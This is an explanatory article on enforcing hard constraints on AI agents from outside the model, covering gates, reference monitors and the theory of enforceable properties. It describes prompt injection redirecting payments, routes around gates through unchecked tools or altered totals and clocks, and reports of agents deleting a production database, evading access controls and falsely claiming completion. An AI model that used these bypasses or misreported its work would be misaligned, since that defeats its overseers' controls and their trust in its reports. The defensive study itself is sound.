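# Runtime enforcement of hard constraints on AI agents from outside the model

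## What does it mean to enforce a constraint outside the model?

An AI agent is a program in which a machine-learning model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model may steer a robot, or it may be a large language model that reads email, edits files and pays bills. Runtime enforcement puts another component between the choice and its execution, so that certain actions never take effect, whatever the model proposes. A rule enforced this way is a hard constraint. Developers can also penalise violations during training or prohibit them in the prompt, but neither makes the rule hard, because a violation still takes effect if the model proposes it anyway. An enforcer is any component outside the model that determines whether a proposed action takes effect, and a gate is an enforcer that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect.

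Operating systems enforced constraints from outside the program long before AI agents existed. They restrict what a running program can access, on the assumption that it might be hostile. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, point out that coding agents took over many of an operating system's jobs within about three years, while their makers treated the model as a cooperative component. They looked for agent counterparts to 116 textbook operating-system mechanisms and judged 65 to be missing, most of them protections.

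### One step of an agent's loop

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the simple example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three rules.

1. It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Its transfers to any one payee never add up to more than a fixed cap per day.
3. Once the user has revoked its access, it sends nothing further.

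All three are what theorists call safety properties, which require that something never happen. A program can check the cap and the revocation exactly. The rule on personal data is harder to check because it requires judging whether a given email contains any.

Suppose the cap is 500 euros and the assistant has already paid a supplier 300 today when a new invoice arrives for 250. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, puts the text of the invoice and the user's request in the model's input. This is the observation. The model returns text that includes a structured request to call the transfer tool with the supplier's name and the amount. This request is a proposed action, and the invoice is still unpaid. The action boundary is the point at which the harness would hand the request to the payment service. Beyond that point money moves, and the service's answer becomes the next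 observation. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same kind of loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the harness takes the user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the work of a gate at the boundary as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The gate suspends the call, computes the state that would result, and checks that projected state against the rule. In the example, the projection is 550 euros to one payee, which is over the cap. The gate therefore discards the projection, and the payment service never receives the request. The model gets a message explaining the refusal and can then try something else, such as asking the user. Checking before sending matters because, as *Kairos* (2026) notes, an effect on an outside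 party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent. To judge the transfer, the gate needed both the call and the trace, meaning the sequence of actions that have taken effect so far, with their arguments.

Much of the theory of enforcement uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* a is something the agent can do in it. A *reward* is a number the designer assigns to what happens, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent's *policy* is its learned way of choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of choosing a in state s. (Security engineers also call a written prohibition a "policy", but "rule" or "constraint" is clearer here.) A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines states, actions and rewards with P(s′ | s, a), the probability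 that action a in state s leads to state s′.

"Markov" means assuming that the present state and action determine those probabilities, so earlier history adds no information. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the assistant's state left out how much each payee had received today, the same state could precede both a permitted transfer and a forbidden one. Including the running totals fixes this. However, a language-model agent rarely has access to the whole state. It receives observations, such as the invoice, and acts on as much of their history as its input contains.

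### Where bad proposals come from

The most ordinary reason for the assistant to propose a forbidden transfer is error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk from the τ²-bench benchmark, in which the model has the airline's rules in writing but the tools execute any well-formed call. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. For example, the agent might cancel a booking against the airline's rules and then report the job done. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts, but only 8% of tasks succeeded in all five attempts, so the failures were not confined to a few hopeless tasks.

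A second source is text that somebody else wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where the model will read them. Direct injections arrive through the user's own input channel, while indirect ones sit in a web page, document or email that the agent consults for a legitimate reason. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats the indirect form as a problem of authority, because the source of that content has no right to direct the system but still influences what it does. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), the attack works because applications put the developer's instructions and third-party data into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to keep them separate. In an agent, an injected instruction can do more than produce a wrong answer. It can change which tool the model calls and with what arguments, as *The Claws in Plain Sight*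 (2026) explains, so the supplier's invoice could include a line that redirects the payment. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an undefended agent built on a 26-billion-parameter model against the standard attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such injections. The attack achieved its goal in between 7% and 70% of cases, depending on the suite of tasks.

The model might also be pursuing a goal of its own that the rule obstructs. Designers of enforcers can plan for this without determining how likely it is. *Agenra* (2026) combines a language for writing authorisation rules with a monitor that checks them, and is intended to block violating calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

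A gate works the same way in all of these cases, but the reason a proposal is bad affects how much a gap in the rule matters. A model that makes a mistake runs into the gap by accident, whereas an attacker, or a model with a goal that the rule blocks, may look for it. Anderson (1972) complained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that designers of the commercial computers of his day had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic and built controls that could contain only accidents and errors.

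### Training, prompting and refusing

Developers have broadly three ways to keep the assistant from exceeding its cap. They can train the model until it seldom proposes a transfer above the cap, write the cap into its prompt, or have software block the transfer.

Training changes the policy, and its effect depends on the learned behavior generalizing to situations not seen in training. Yu and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter model, trained specifically to resist injections, on which only 1.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeed. But that rate was measured on known attacks, and they note that the tool still runs whatever call the model makes.

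A rule in the prompt works only if the model applies it at the right moment, no other text in the input overrides it, and the model has the facts the rule refers to. In an airline simulation, Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of their undefended agent's state-changing calls (234 of 353) broke rules in its prompt. The figure falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of a clause on asking the customer for confirmation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that added an organisation's general rules to the prompt but withheld the particulars needed to apply them, much like telling an assistant to write only to approved recipients without showing it the list. Adding the rules helped, but violations still occurred in 122 of the 300 risky cases, down from 286.

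Refusing to execute an action depends instead on whether the enforcer is in the action's path, whether its code is correct, and what rule it applies. With a gate in place, Yu and colleagues measured violations in 2.6% of state-changing calls (3 of 116) in the airline simulation. In the benchmark's retail simulation, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A deterministic gate always gives the same verdict on the same input, so the remaining violations presumably come from differences between the gate's rules and the fuller set the experimenters used for scoring.

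Blocking an action does not make the model more competent. The agent still has to find a permitted way to finish its task, and it may fail. Training and prompting therefore remain useful alongside a gate, because a model that proposes fewer violations has to recover from fewer blocks.

### The reference monitor

The usual test of whether an enforcer's refusals amount to a guarantee is a set of three requirements from Anderson's report. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share computers and write programs on them. A malicious user would therefore already have legitimate access. The report proposed a mechanism, called a reference monitor, that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for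 "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson illustrated a failure to meet these requirements with a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III. Its hardware had a sort of monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which acted on the program's behalf with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. As evidence that the system did not resist tampering, Anderson cited only the number of penetration exercises that had succeeded.

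Each requirement also applies to the assistant. If the gate checks only the transfer tool and the assistant has another tool that can make payments, it can use that tool to exceed the cap. Li and colleagues found this kind of gap in a commercial coding agent. The check blocked one tool from writing a file outside the permitted folder but did not cover another tool that could write it. The file was written in all five runs with a live model, in four of them after the first tool was blocked. Anderson held that any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.

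Altering the data a gate reads can defeat it even if its code is untouched. If the assistant can edit the file that holds the day's running totals, it can get around the daily cap by lowering them. Changing the date the gate reads would also work, because the cap resets at midnight. When Li and colleagues had a tool return a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. Ray's version of the rule therefore takes the date from a trusted clock.

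The requirement that a gate be small and analysable is the easiest to neglect, because an unverified gate may work perfectly well, even though nobody can know that it does. The gates of Reddy and colleagues, for instance, are short deterministic functions, but if one crashes, the surrounding program lets the call through. They chose this to avoid blocking legitimate work, which is reasonable in an experiment on task success. But a hard constraint enforced this way is guaranteed only on inputs that do not crash the gate.

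Li and colleagues argue that a rule in the prompt meets none of these requirements. The model may not follow the rule, injected text in the same input can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to show what effect the rule will have. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. Some products use a second language model as the monitor, and Li and colleagues doubt this approach because the monitor reads text written by the first model, which might mislead it. They did not test this by trying to write misleading text, so their doubt is based on argument alone.

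Whether an enforcer qualifies as a reference monitor depends partly on how it is deployed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy for tool calls that runs in a separate process, out of the agent's reach, and checks calls with deterministic layers that can be tested in isolation. The proxy checks every call only if it is the only route between the model and the tools, which depends on how it is installed. Anderson also listed assumptions behind his concept, including working hardware and the positive identification of every user. Identifying the user matters for the assistant's third rule, because the enforcer has to know that a message revoking or restoring access really comes from the user.

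### Always applied, and still the wrong rule

A perfect reference monitor ensures that a rule applies every time, but not that it is the right rule. People easily confuse an unenforced rule with a wrong one because the two failures look alike from the outside, with harm occurring even though an enforcer was in place.

Reddy and colleagues ran four gates through the same mechanism, so each checked every call that concerned it. One gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, fired 161 times and was right every time. Another was enforced just as reliably, but only 5% of its rejections were correct. In a more drastic example from Yu and colleagues, a language model translated the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule for a gate. The rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so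 no conversation could have recovered.

Wrong rules also let harm through. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory returns a false address while the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up. *Agenra* adds that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. The email and payments assistant could transfer 400 euros to the wrong supplier without breaking any of its three rules. Such cases will probably persist because, according to *Kairos*, whether an effect is authorised often depends on an intent that the monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

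### Where an enforcer can sit

In reinforcement learning, the enforcer sits between the policy and the motor or game controller that would execute the policy's chosen action. Researchers call this enforcer a shield when it is computed from a model of the environment and also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Ray groups shields with tool-call interceptors because both check an action before it takes effect. But shields assume a manageable model of the environment and conditions that a program can check exactly, whereas tool calls can contain any text or amount, and some rules about them require a fallible judge.

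An enforcer at the tool-call interface has access to the tool's name and arguments, and it can look up records before allowing or blocking the call. This makes it the natural place to enforce the assistant's daily cap. However, it does not monitor what happens inside a program that a tool has started. The operating system can at least monitor every file and process that the program touches, regardless of which tool started it. An enforcer on the network can monitor the traffic that leaves the machine. In two of the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, the built-in tool for fetching web pages checked which host it was contacting, but another tool could reach the same host unchecked. A network filter would have covered both tools, provided that all traffic passed through it.

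The lower in the system an enforcer operates, the fewer ways there are to bypass it, but the less information it has about what an action is for. A network filter can allow the assistant to connect only to the company's mail server, but if the connection is encrypted, the filter cannot check whether an email contains a customer's home address.

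## Which constraints can an enforcer guarantee in principle?

A gate at the action boundary must decide on each action before it takes effect, using only the trace and the proposed action. That is enough to enforce the daily cap on transfers. It is not enough for some other rules, however well engineers build the gate, because compliance depends on what happens later or on what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits for ordinary programs long before language-model agents existed, and Ray has since adapted their results to agents that call tools.

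### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

A *run* is everything an agent does once it starts, and it may never end. The trace at any moment is a *prefix* of the run, the part that has happened so far. The simplest rules, which theorists call *properties*, permit or forbid each run based on that run alone.

A finite trace is a *bad prefix* if the rule forbids every continuation of it. For example, under a cap of 100 euros per payee per day, a trace in which the assistant has paid one supplier 110 euros today is a bad prefix, because no later action changes the fact that it exceeded the cap. A *safety property* is a rule under which every forbidden run begins with a bad prefix. A violation therefore happens at a definite step, and a gate can prevent it by blocking that step. The term also covers rules unrelated to danger, such as a ban on writing emails in French.

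A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happen. Formally, every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule, so there are no bad prefixes. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. If the assistant pays a supplier and a year passes without a confirmation, the rule is still unbroken because one could still come. Only an infinite run in which the confirmation never comes breaks the rule.

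Many rules combine safety and liveness requirements. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) give the example of a computer user who may collect credentials any number of times but must then log in, and never as the all-powerful "root" user. The ban on root is a safety requirement, and the requirement to log in eventually is a liveness requirement. The paper cites a proof that every property breaks down into one safety and one liveness property, so it makes sense to ask which part of a rule an enforcer can guarantee.

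### What a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies enforcers that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating system protections work this way. Tools that analyse a program's code before it runs are outside this class because the code contains information about all possible runs, while a monitor has only the current run.

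Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts.

1. The monitor observes a single run, so its verdict can depend only on that run. The rule must therefore be a property.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the trace so far would count as a violation were the program to stop now, the monitor cannot let it pass in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might indeed stop. It has to reject the trace, and this rules out every continuation as well.
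3. The monitor can reject a run only at some particular step, after finitely many actions.

Together, these mean that every forbidden run has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. The rule on confirmations is not a safety property. A monitor that halts the program at the payment also stops runs in which the confirmation would have come. If it lets the payment through, it can never detect that the rule has been broken.

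Adding a deadline, such as requiring the confirmation within 24 hours, turns the rule into a safety property, because a trace in which 24 hours have passed without a confirmation is a bad prefix. But not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is also a deadline, a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Counting the program's own steps instead of seconds makes the rule enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. For the assistant, a gate could allow at most ten other actions to take effect between a payment and its confirmation, and block the eleventh. This still does not guarantee a confirmation, because the assistant may stop working. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who must do nothing but deliver once a customer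 has paid. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else but cannot make the seller deliver.

Ligatti and colleagues later stated exactly which safety properties a halting monitor can enforce. A program must be able to decide whether any finite trace complies with the property, and the property must permit doing nothing. The second condition excludes only one computable safety property, the one that forbids everything, including inaction.

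Schneider's result implies that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, because removing further runs can never break a safety property. A developer can therefore approximate a difficult rule with a stricter one, although this blocks some legitimate work, and the strictest possible rule blocks everything. The result also implies that several monitors in a row enforce all their rules at once, so a developer can write the cap and the revocation rule as separate small gates and check each one alone.

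Agent gates usually refuse one action and let the agent try another, and they rarely halt the agent. Schneider found that giving a monitor the option to notify the program of a refused step, instead of halting it, does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, gave an algorithm that takes any formula from the safety part of an expressive logic and generates a monitor that enforces it by suppressing actions. One of their examples is a server that must answer each request before it accepts the next.

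### Suppressing and inserting actions

The monitor is limited to safety properties by what it can do as well as by what it can observe. Ligatti and colleagues studied a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. This lets it hold actions back and release them later.

To enforce the confirmation rule, for example, the edit automaton withholds a payment when the program calls for it, but lets the program continue as though the payment had gone through. If the program later issues the confirmation, the automaton releases the payment and the confirmation in their original order. If the program never issues one, the automaton never releases the payment. Outside observers therefore see only compliant traces, and a compliant run keeps all its actions, though with a delay. Ligatti and colleagues compare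 the technique to a database transaction, in which a group of changes becomes permanent only once the whole group is complete.

Edit automata can provably enforce every *renewal property*, provided that doing nothing is permitted and a program can decide whether a finite trace complies. A renewal property permits an endless run exactly when the trace so far complies at infinitely many points in the run. At each of these points, the automaton can safely release the actions it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including the confirmation rule if any later confirmation satisfies it.

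Even this monitor fails if the rule changes slightly. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always makes a new payment before it confirms the previous one. Every payment eventually gets its confirmation, so the rule permits the run. But at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so the monitor can never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues demonstrate this with a program of the same structure, which opens and closes resources in an overlapping sequence.

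The more serious difficulty for AI agents is that a monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without the action's real effects. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For example, a monitor cannot withhold an email until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. Similarly, if the confirmation in the payments rule is a receipt from the supplier, the receipt will not arrive while the monitor withholds the payment. Some actions also change their meaning when delayed, and a monitor may be unable to insert others because it lacks a secret key they require.

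Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, built these limits into the theory by sorting actions into four kinds. A monitor can both block and insert *controllable* actions. It can block but not insert *suppressible* ones, insert but not block *insertable* ones, and do neither with *observable* ones. They class sending an email as suppressible, since the monitor can stop it but cannot compose one the program did not request. The monitor can hold an action back and release it later only if the action is controllable. If every action is suppressible, the monitor has the powers Schneider assumed.

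Insertion is more practical in industry. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, placed edit automata on separate trusted hardware between controllers and the equipment they run. If malware in a controller leaves out a required command, the enforcer can issue that command itself before the controller's work cycle ends. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment system with five pieces of malware. A correct command to a pump or valve is easy to generate because it comes from a short, fixed list, unlike an email to a customer. A payment falls somewhere in between. If the payment service accepts drafts and executes them only on release, the enforcer regains the ability to wait, but payments take longer.

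### Ray's theorem for tool-using agents

Ray characterises exactly which constraints an enforcer can still guarantee when it must decide on each tool call immediately and the effects are irreversible. The characterisation depends on two requirements that researchers have long placed on enforcers.

*Soundness* means that no violation takes effect, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes. *Transparency* means that if the agent's proposals comply with the rule, they all go through unchanged. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for a safety property and a gate that allows everything is transparent. Ray's version of transparency is stricter than Ligatti and colleagues' because a compliant action must go through at its own step and cannot be held back.

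According to the theorem, a deterministic gate can meet both requirements for a rule that permits at least one run if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's own machinery can recognise its *good prefixes*, the finite traces that still have a permitted continuation. Ray uses a type of automaton for this machinery, with a finite set of control states, a few registers that store values such as a user's name, and counters that it can keep separately for each payee or other key. A more general version allows the gate to be any program. The rule must then be a safety property for which some program can decide whether a finite trace is a good prefix.

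One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any proposed action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one, leaving the automaton's state unchanged. The trace stays good, so the gate is sound. A compliant agent never proposes such an action, so the gate is also transparent.

No cleverer gate can do more. Suppose the assistant makes a payment and then reads email forever, without a confirmation. At each step, the trace so far is also the beginning of a compliant run in which the confirmation comes next. The gate cannot distinguish the two runs, so transparency requires it to allow the step. It therefore allows every step, and the entire rule-breaking run takes effect. Choosing at random does not help, because transparency still requires the gate to allow each step with certainty.

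Ray slips in defining a violation as the appearance of a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so under this definition a gate that allows everything would enforce the confirmation rule. The argument works once soundness requires the whole run to comply, as Ligatti and colleagues define it. Ray's paper is a single-author preprint, which is a reason to rely on it most where it agrees with earlier work. The restriction to safety properties does agree, and Ray presents it as a refinement of known results.

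Letting the gate replace an action instead of blocking it does not extend the set of enforceable rules either, but it can let the agent get more done within them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that tries to revise the agent's call so that it still serves the user's purpose, and proves that the rules permit the revised call. For the cap, the gate might reduce the transfer to the amount still available.

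The first of the theorem's two assumptions is that blocking an action is always harmless, because a refused action has no external effect and so cannot complete a violation. This is reasonable for emails and payments but wrong for a moving vehicle, which keeps moving when the enforcer refuses a command. Shields for physical systems therefore need a model of the environment.

The other concession is in the phrase "relative to given predicates". A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the trace and the proposed action, such as "this email contains personal data". Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives the correct answer for each predicate in a fixed list. Under that assumption, the rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is as enforceable as the cap. So is "never do anything harmful", if one of the predicates correctly identifies harmful actions. The theorem guarantees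 that the gate will apply the answers properly, but does not establish whether correct answers can be obtained. Ray separately analyses gates that depend on fallible judges, in terms of their error rates.

### The daily cap as an automaton

Checking the cap requires no judgement and illustrates the theorem's recipe. The automaton keeps a total s for each payee on each day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes to transfer an amount v, the gate checks whether s + v is at most the cap c. If it is, the gate allows the transfer and s becomes s + v. Otherwise, the gate blocks the transfer and s stays the same.

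With a cap of 100 euros and three proposed transfers to one payee on the same day, the automaton goes through these steps:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | allow | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 | allow | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 110 | block | 90 |

The trace "60, 30" is a good prefix and "60, 30, 20" is a bad one, so the gate allows the first two actions and blocks the third.

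The total must count only transfers that took effect. If the gate also added the blocked 20 euros, its total would be 110. It would then be sound but not transparent, because it would refuse a later transfer of 10 euros that the rule permits. Each payee has a separate total for each day, so the gate never has to reset a counter at midnight. The gate takes the date from the trusted clock because the automaton does not measure time.

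### Can a tool check the rules themselves?

A developer might mistakenly write a rule that blocks a transfer only if the day's total is both above 100 and below 50. This rule never blocks anything, but in operation it looks the same as a rule that nobody has tried to break yet. Developers would benefit from a tool that checks whether a set of rules can ever block anything.

Ray proves that if a rule language is too expressive, no tool can tell for every rule set whether a rule ever forbids anything. A language is already too expressive if it has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero, because two such counters and a finite list of instructions can imitate any computer program. One can therefore write a rule that forbids an action exactly when a chosen program finishes. A tool that could always tell whether such a rule ever forbids anything could also tell whether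 any program finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that this is impossible in general.

The gate still works, because at each step it only has to update its counters and check the result, which is easy. But the developer can no longer always tell in advance whether a rule set written in the language will ever have an effect.

Ray also describes a narrower language in which a tool can always answer the question. In this language, counters may only go up, and rules may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but not with another counter. Counters for one payee may not affect the rules for another. The language can still express caps per recipient, quotas per hour or day, overall quotas on a fixed list of resources, a ban on sending after revocation, and a requirement to authenticate before access.

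Two simplifications make the check possible. First, if the cap is 100 and totals never fall, the tool can treat every total above 100 as 101, so it needs to consider only the values from 0 to 101. Second, payees do not affect one another, so if any payee's total can exceed the cap, it can do so with that payee considered alone. The tool therefore has to examine only one payee, even if the assistant might pay millions. With these simplifications, the check is in the complexity class PSPACE, meaning the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, though the time it takes can still grow exponentially. Ray supports the proof with a program that exhaustively compares the simplified and full versions for small cases, with caps up to three and traces up to five actions long. He describes the program as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

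Some rules that a company might well want fall outside this language. One example is the rule that the assistant must never pay out more than it has taken in, which compares two running totals. A gate can still enforce this rule, but Ray's result does not guarantee that a tool can analyse a rule set that includes it.

### Secrets and runs that never happened

Under all the rules so far, whether a run complies depends on that run alone. This is not true of some secrecy rules, so a gate cannot enforce them. A gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule either, but for a different reason.

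Suppose an assistant has read in the user's email about a job offer that it must not reveal. A colleague proposes a meeting on Thursday, and the assistant replies that the user is busy. If the assistant would have sent the same reply without the offer, the colleague learns nothing about it. But if the assistant would otherwise have accepted the meeting, the reply reveals information about the offer, at least to a colleague who can guess the reason. The gate can inspect only the trace, which is the same in both cases, so it must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one of them.

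Schneider argues more generally that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values the second variable takes in other possible runs, so a rule against such flows is a condition on the whole set of runs and not a property. Khoury and Hallé likewise note that monitors cannot in general enforce *noninterference*, a family of secrecy rules that require comparing several runs.

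Blocking more actions can also break rules of this kind, though it can never break a safety property. Suppose an assistant sometimes accepts Thursday meetings and sometimes declines, regardless of whether there is an offer, so its replies reveal nothing about the offer. If a gate then removes some of the possible runs by blocking acceptances only when there is an offer, every acceptance that gets through reveals to the colleague that there is no offer.

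An enforcer can instead enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may send no messages once it has read a file. The automaton for this needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it refuses every message, including harmless ones, which would make an email assistant almost useless. Systems that track which data went into each tool call apply a finer version of the same idea. But even the two-state rule works only if the gate detects every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system.

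### Ten ordinary prohibitions

The table sorts ten rules for the email and payments assistant by whether a gate that decides on each action immediately could guarantee them.

| The assistant must never… | Can a gate guarantee it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| transfer more than 100 euros to one payee in a day | Exactly | One total per payee and day, with the date from a trusted clock |
| send anything after the user revokes its access | Exactly | A single flag that the revocation sets |
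| open an account for a person who has not authenticated | Exactly | The gate stores the authenticated identity and compares it with the requester's |
| send a message after reading a file | Exactly | Two states, if the gate recognises every way to read and send |
| email personal data to someone who is not on the approved list | Given a reliable predicate | Checking the list is exact, but recognising personal data takes judgement |
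| send an insulting message | Given a reliable predicate | Whether a message is insulting depends on its meaning and context |
| buy something the user did not ask for | Given a reliable predicate | Something has to interpret what the user's request covers |
| leave a payment unconfirmed forever | No | The confirmation could always still come, so no finite trace breaks the rule |
| keep a customer waiting for more than an hour | No | Time passes whatever the gate blocks |
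| let its emails reveal, even indirectly, that the user has a job offer | No | The answer depends on what it would have written without the offer |

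## How is a prohibition in ordinary language turned into a rule that a program can check?

People write most prohibitions as ordinary sentences, but a gate can only apply a condition that a program can evaluate. Somebody has to translate the sentence into such a condition, and the translation determines what the gate will prevent. For example, the instruction "do not delete the user's data", given to an agent that organises files, leaves open whether emptying a file counts as deleting it, whether a temporary file the agent just made is the user's data, and whether the agent may delete old scans when the user asks it to. A human assistant could settle these questions as they came up, but whoever writes the rule for a program has to settle them in advance.

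### Three versions of one prohibition

The simplest rule bans a command by name. On Linux and macOS the command `rm` removes files, so the gate blocks any command that contains it. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about agents' actions, and one of its sample conditions recognises destructive commands such as `rm`. The gate needs only the text of the command to apply such a rule. But many programs can destroy a file, and the rule covers only the ones the developer thought of.

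In a stricter version, the developer lists the folders that hold the user's documents, and the enforcer refuses every operation that would delete, rename or change a file there. To catch these operations whichever program attempts them, the enforcer has to observe them in the operating system. The rule does not protect data outside the listed folders, and it also blocks ordinary editing inside them.

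The third version is a condition on the resulting state. After every action, the user must still be able to recover each document that existed when the session began. This is closer to the purpose of the prohibition because it permits an edit as long as the old version survives. The enforcer can ensure that by saving a copy first, but it needs to know the current state and what the action would do to it.

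The table compares the three versions on five actions. A miss is a violating action that the gate lets through, and a false block is a compliant action that it stops.

| Proposed action | Ban on `rm` | Ban on writes to the documents folder | Original documents stay recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's own temporary file with `rm` | False block | Allow | Allow |
| Save an empty file over the user's thesis | Miss | Block | Allow, after saving a copy |
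| Correct a spelling mistake in the thesis | Allow | False block | Allow, after saving a copy |
| Delete customer records from an online database | Miss | Miss | Miss, unless the enforcer can query and copy the database |
| Use `rm` to delete old scans from the documents folder for good, at the user's request | False block | False block | False block |

An exception for deletions that the user requested would fix the last row, but then something has to interpret the request.

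An enforcer can predict the resulting state when each tool has a known effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rules can query a shop's database before a tool call takes effect. One rule permits a refund only to a gift card or to the payment method recorded for the order. Agent-C has to look up that record because it may never have appeared in the agent's earlier tool calls. If the agent proposes to run an arbitrary program, the enforcer may have to run it on a copy of the files and compare the result.

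The enforcer also has to check the state independently of the agent. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes agents that claim to have finished before the required state exists, so the enforcer can't rely on an agent's statement that it has made a backup.

### Matching the enforcement to the rule

Some prohibitions never become as concrete as a list of paths. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, offers a framework for choosing how to enforce a rule, depending on how precisely somebody has defined it. A definition can be strict, often in a formal language, or fuzzy, usually in natural language. Enforcement can be hard, which for Baracaldo means deterministic and often backed by guarantees, or soft, which means that a machine-learning model decides and may get it wrong. (The framework also records where in the application the check takes place.)

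Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever a rule can be defined concretely, such as a list of forbidden words or a restriction on who may access a database. Soft enforcement is acceptable for fuzzy rules because nothing better exists. For example, a trained classifier can look for hateful speech, which no program can define exactly. The same applies to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, which researchers are still trying to define. Some newer tools fall between hard and soft enforcement. They split a complex instruction into small steps so that a program can check the model's work on each step and have it redone if necessary.

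Baracaldo rejects relying on the prompt alone for a concrete rule that a developer could enforce deterministically. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database. Baracaldo objects that such a rule depends entirely on the model it is supposed to restrain, which may prioritize finishing the task over the rule even when nobody is attacking it. Baracaldo cites a study of agents that ran into simulated but harmless errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of these runs, the agent went on to do something dangerous, such as getting around access controls. Prompts also tempt developers because they can write any rule into one, which creates a false sense of security. Baracaldo accepts stating a rule in the prompt as guidance, provided that something else enforces it.

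An experiment in *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this view of prompts by comparing agents given the same rules either as text or as a gate. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the agent broke the rules in 70% of episodes whether or not its prompt stated them. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, stating the rules lowered the rate only from 40% to 39%. With the gate, the rates fell to 0% in ScienceWorld and 1% in WebShop. These low rates are partly built into the design, because violations were counted with the same rules that the gate enforced, so the prompt's tiny effect is the more informative result. Even when a gate blocked an action, explained the rule and gave the agent two more attempts, the agent complied in only 35% of cases in ScienceWorld, compared with 88% in WebShop.

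Baracaldo's axes help a developer choose an enforcer for an existing rule, but they do not measure how well that rule matches the original prohibition. For example, "never run `rm`" is a poor translation of "do not delete the user's data", yet it belongs in the framework's most recommended region because it is concrete and a gate can enforce it deterministically.

### Rules written by language models

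Writing rules in a formal language takes time and expertise, so several groups have tried using language models to write them. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, and three sample rules with the code behind them. For two of the three kinds of agent, they also supplied a tenth of the risky scenarios in a benchmark and tested the resulting rules on the rest.

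- For an agent that writes and runs code, o1 wrote 25 rules, which stopped 87.26% of the risky programs.
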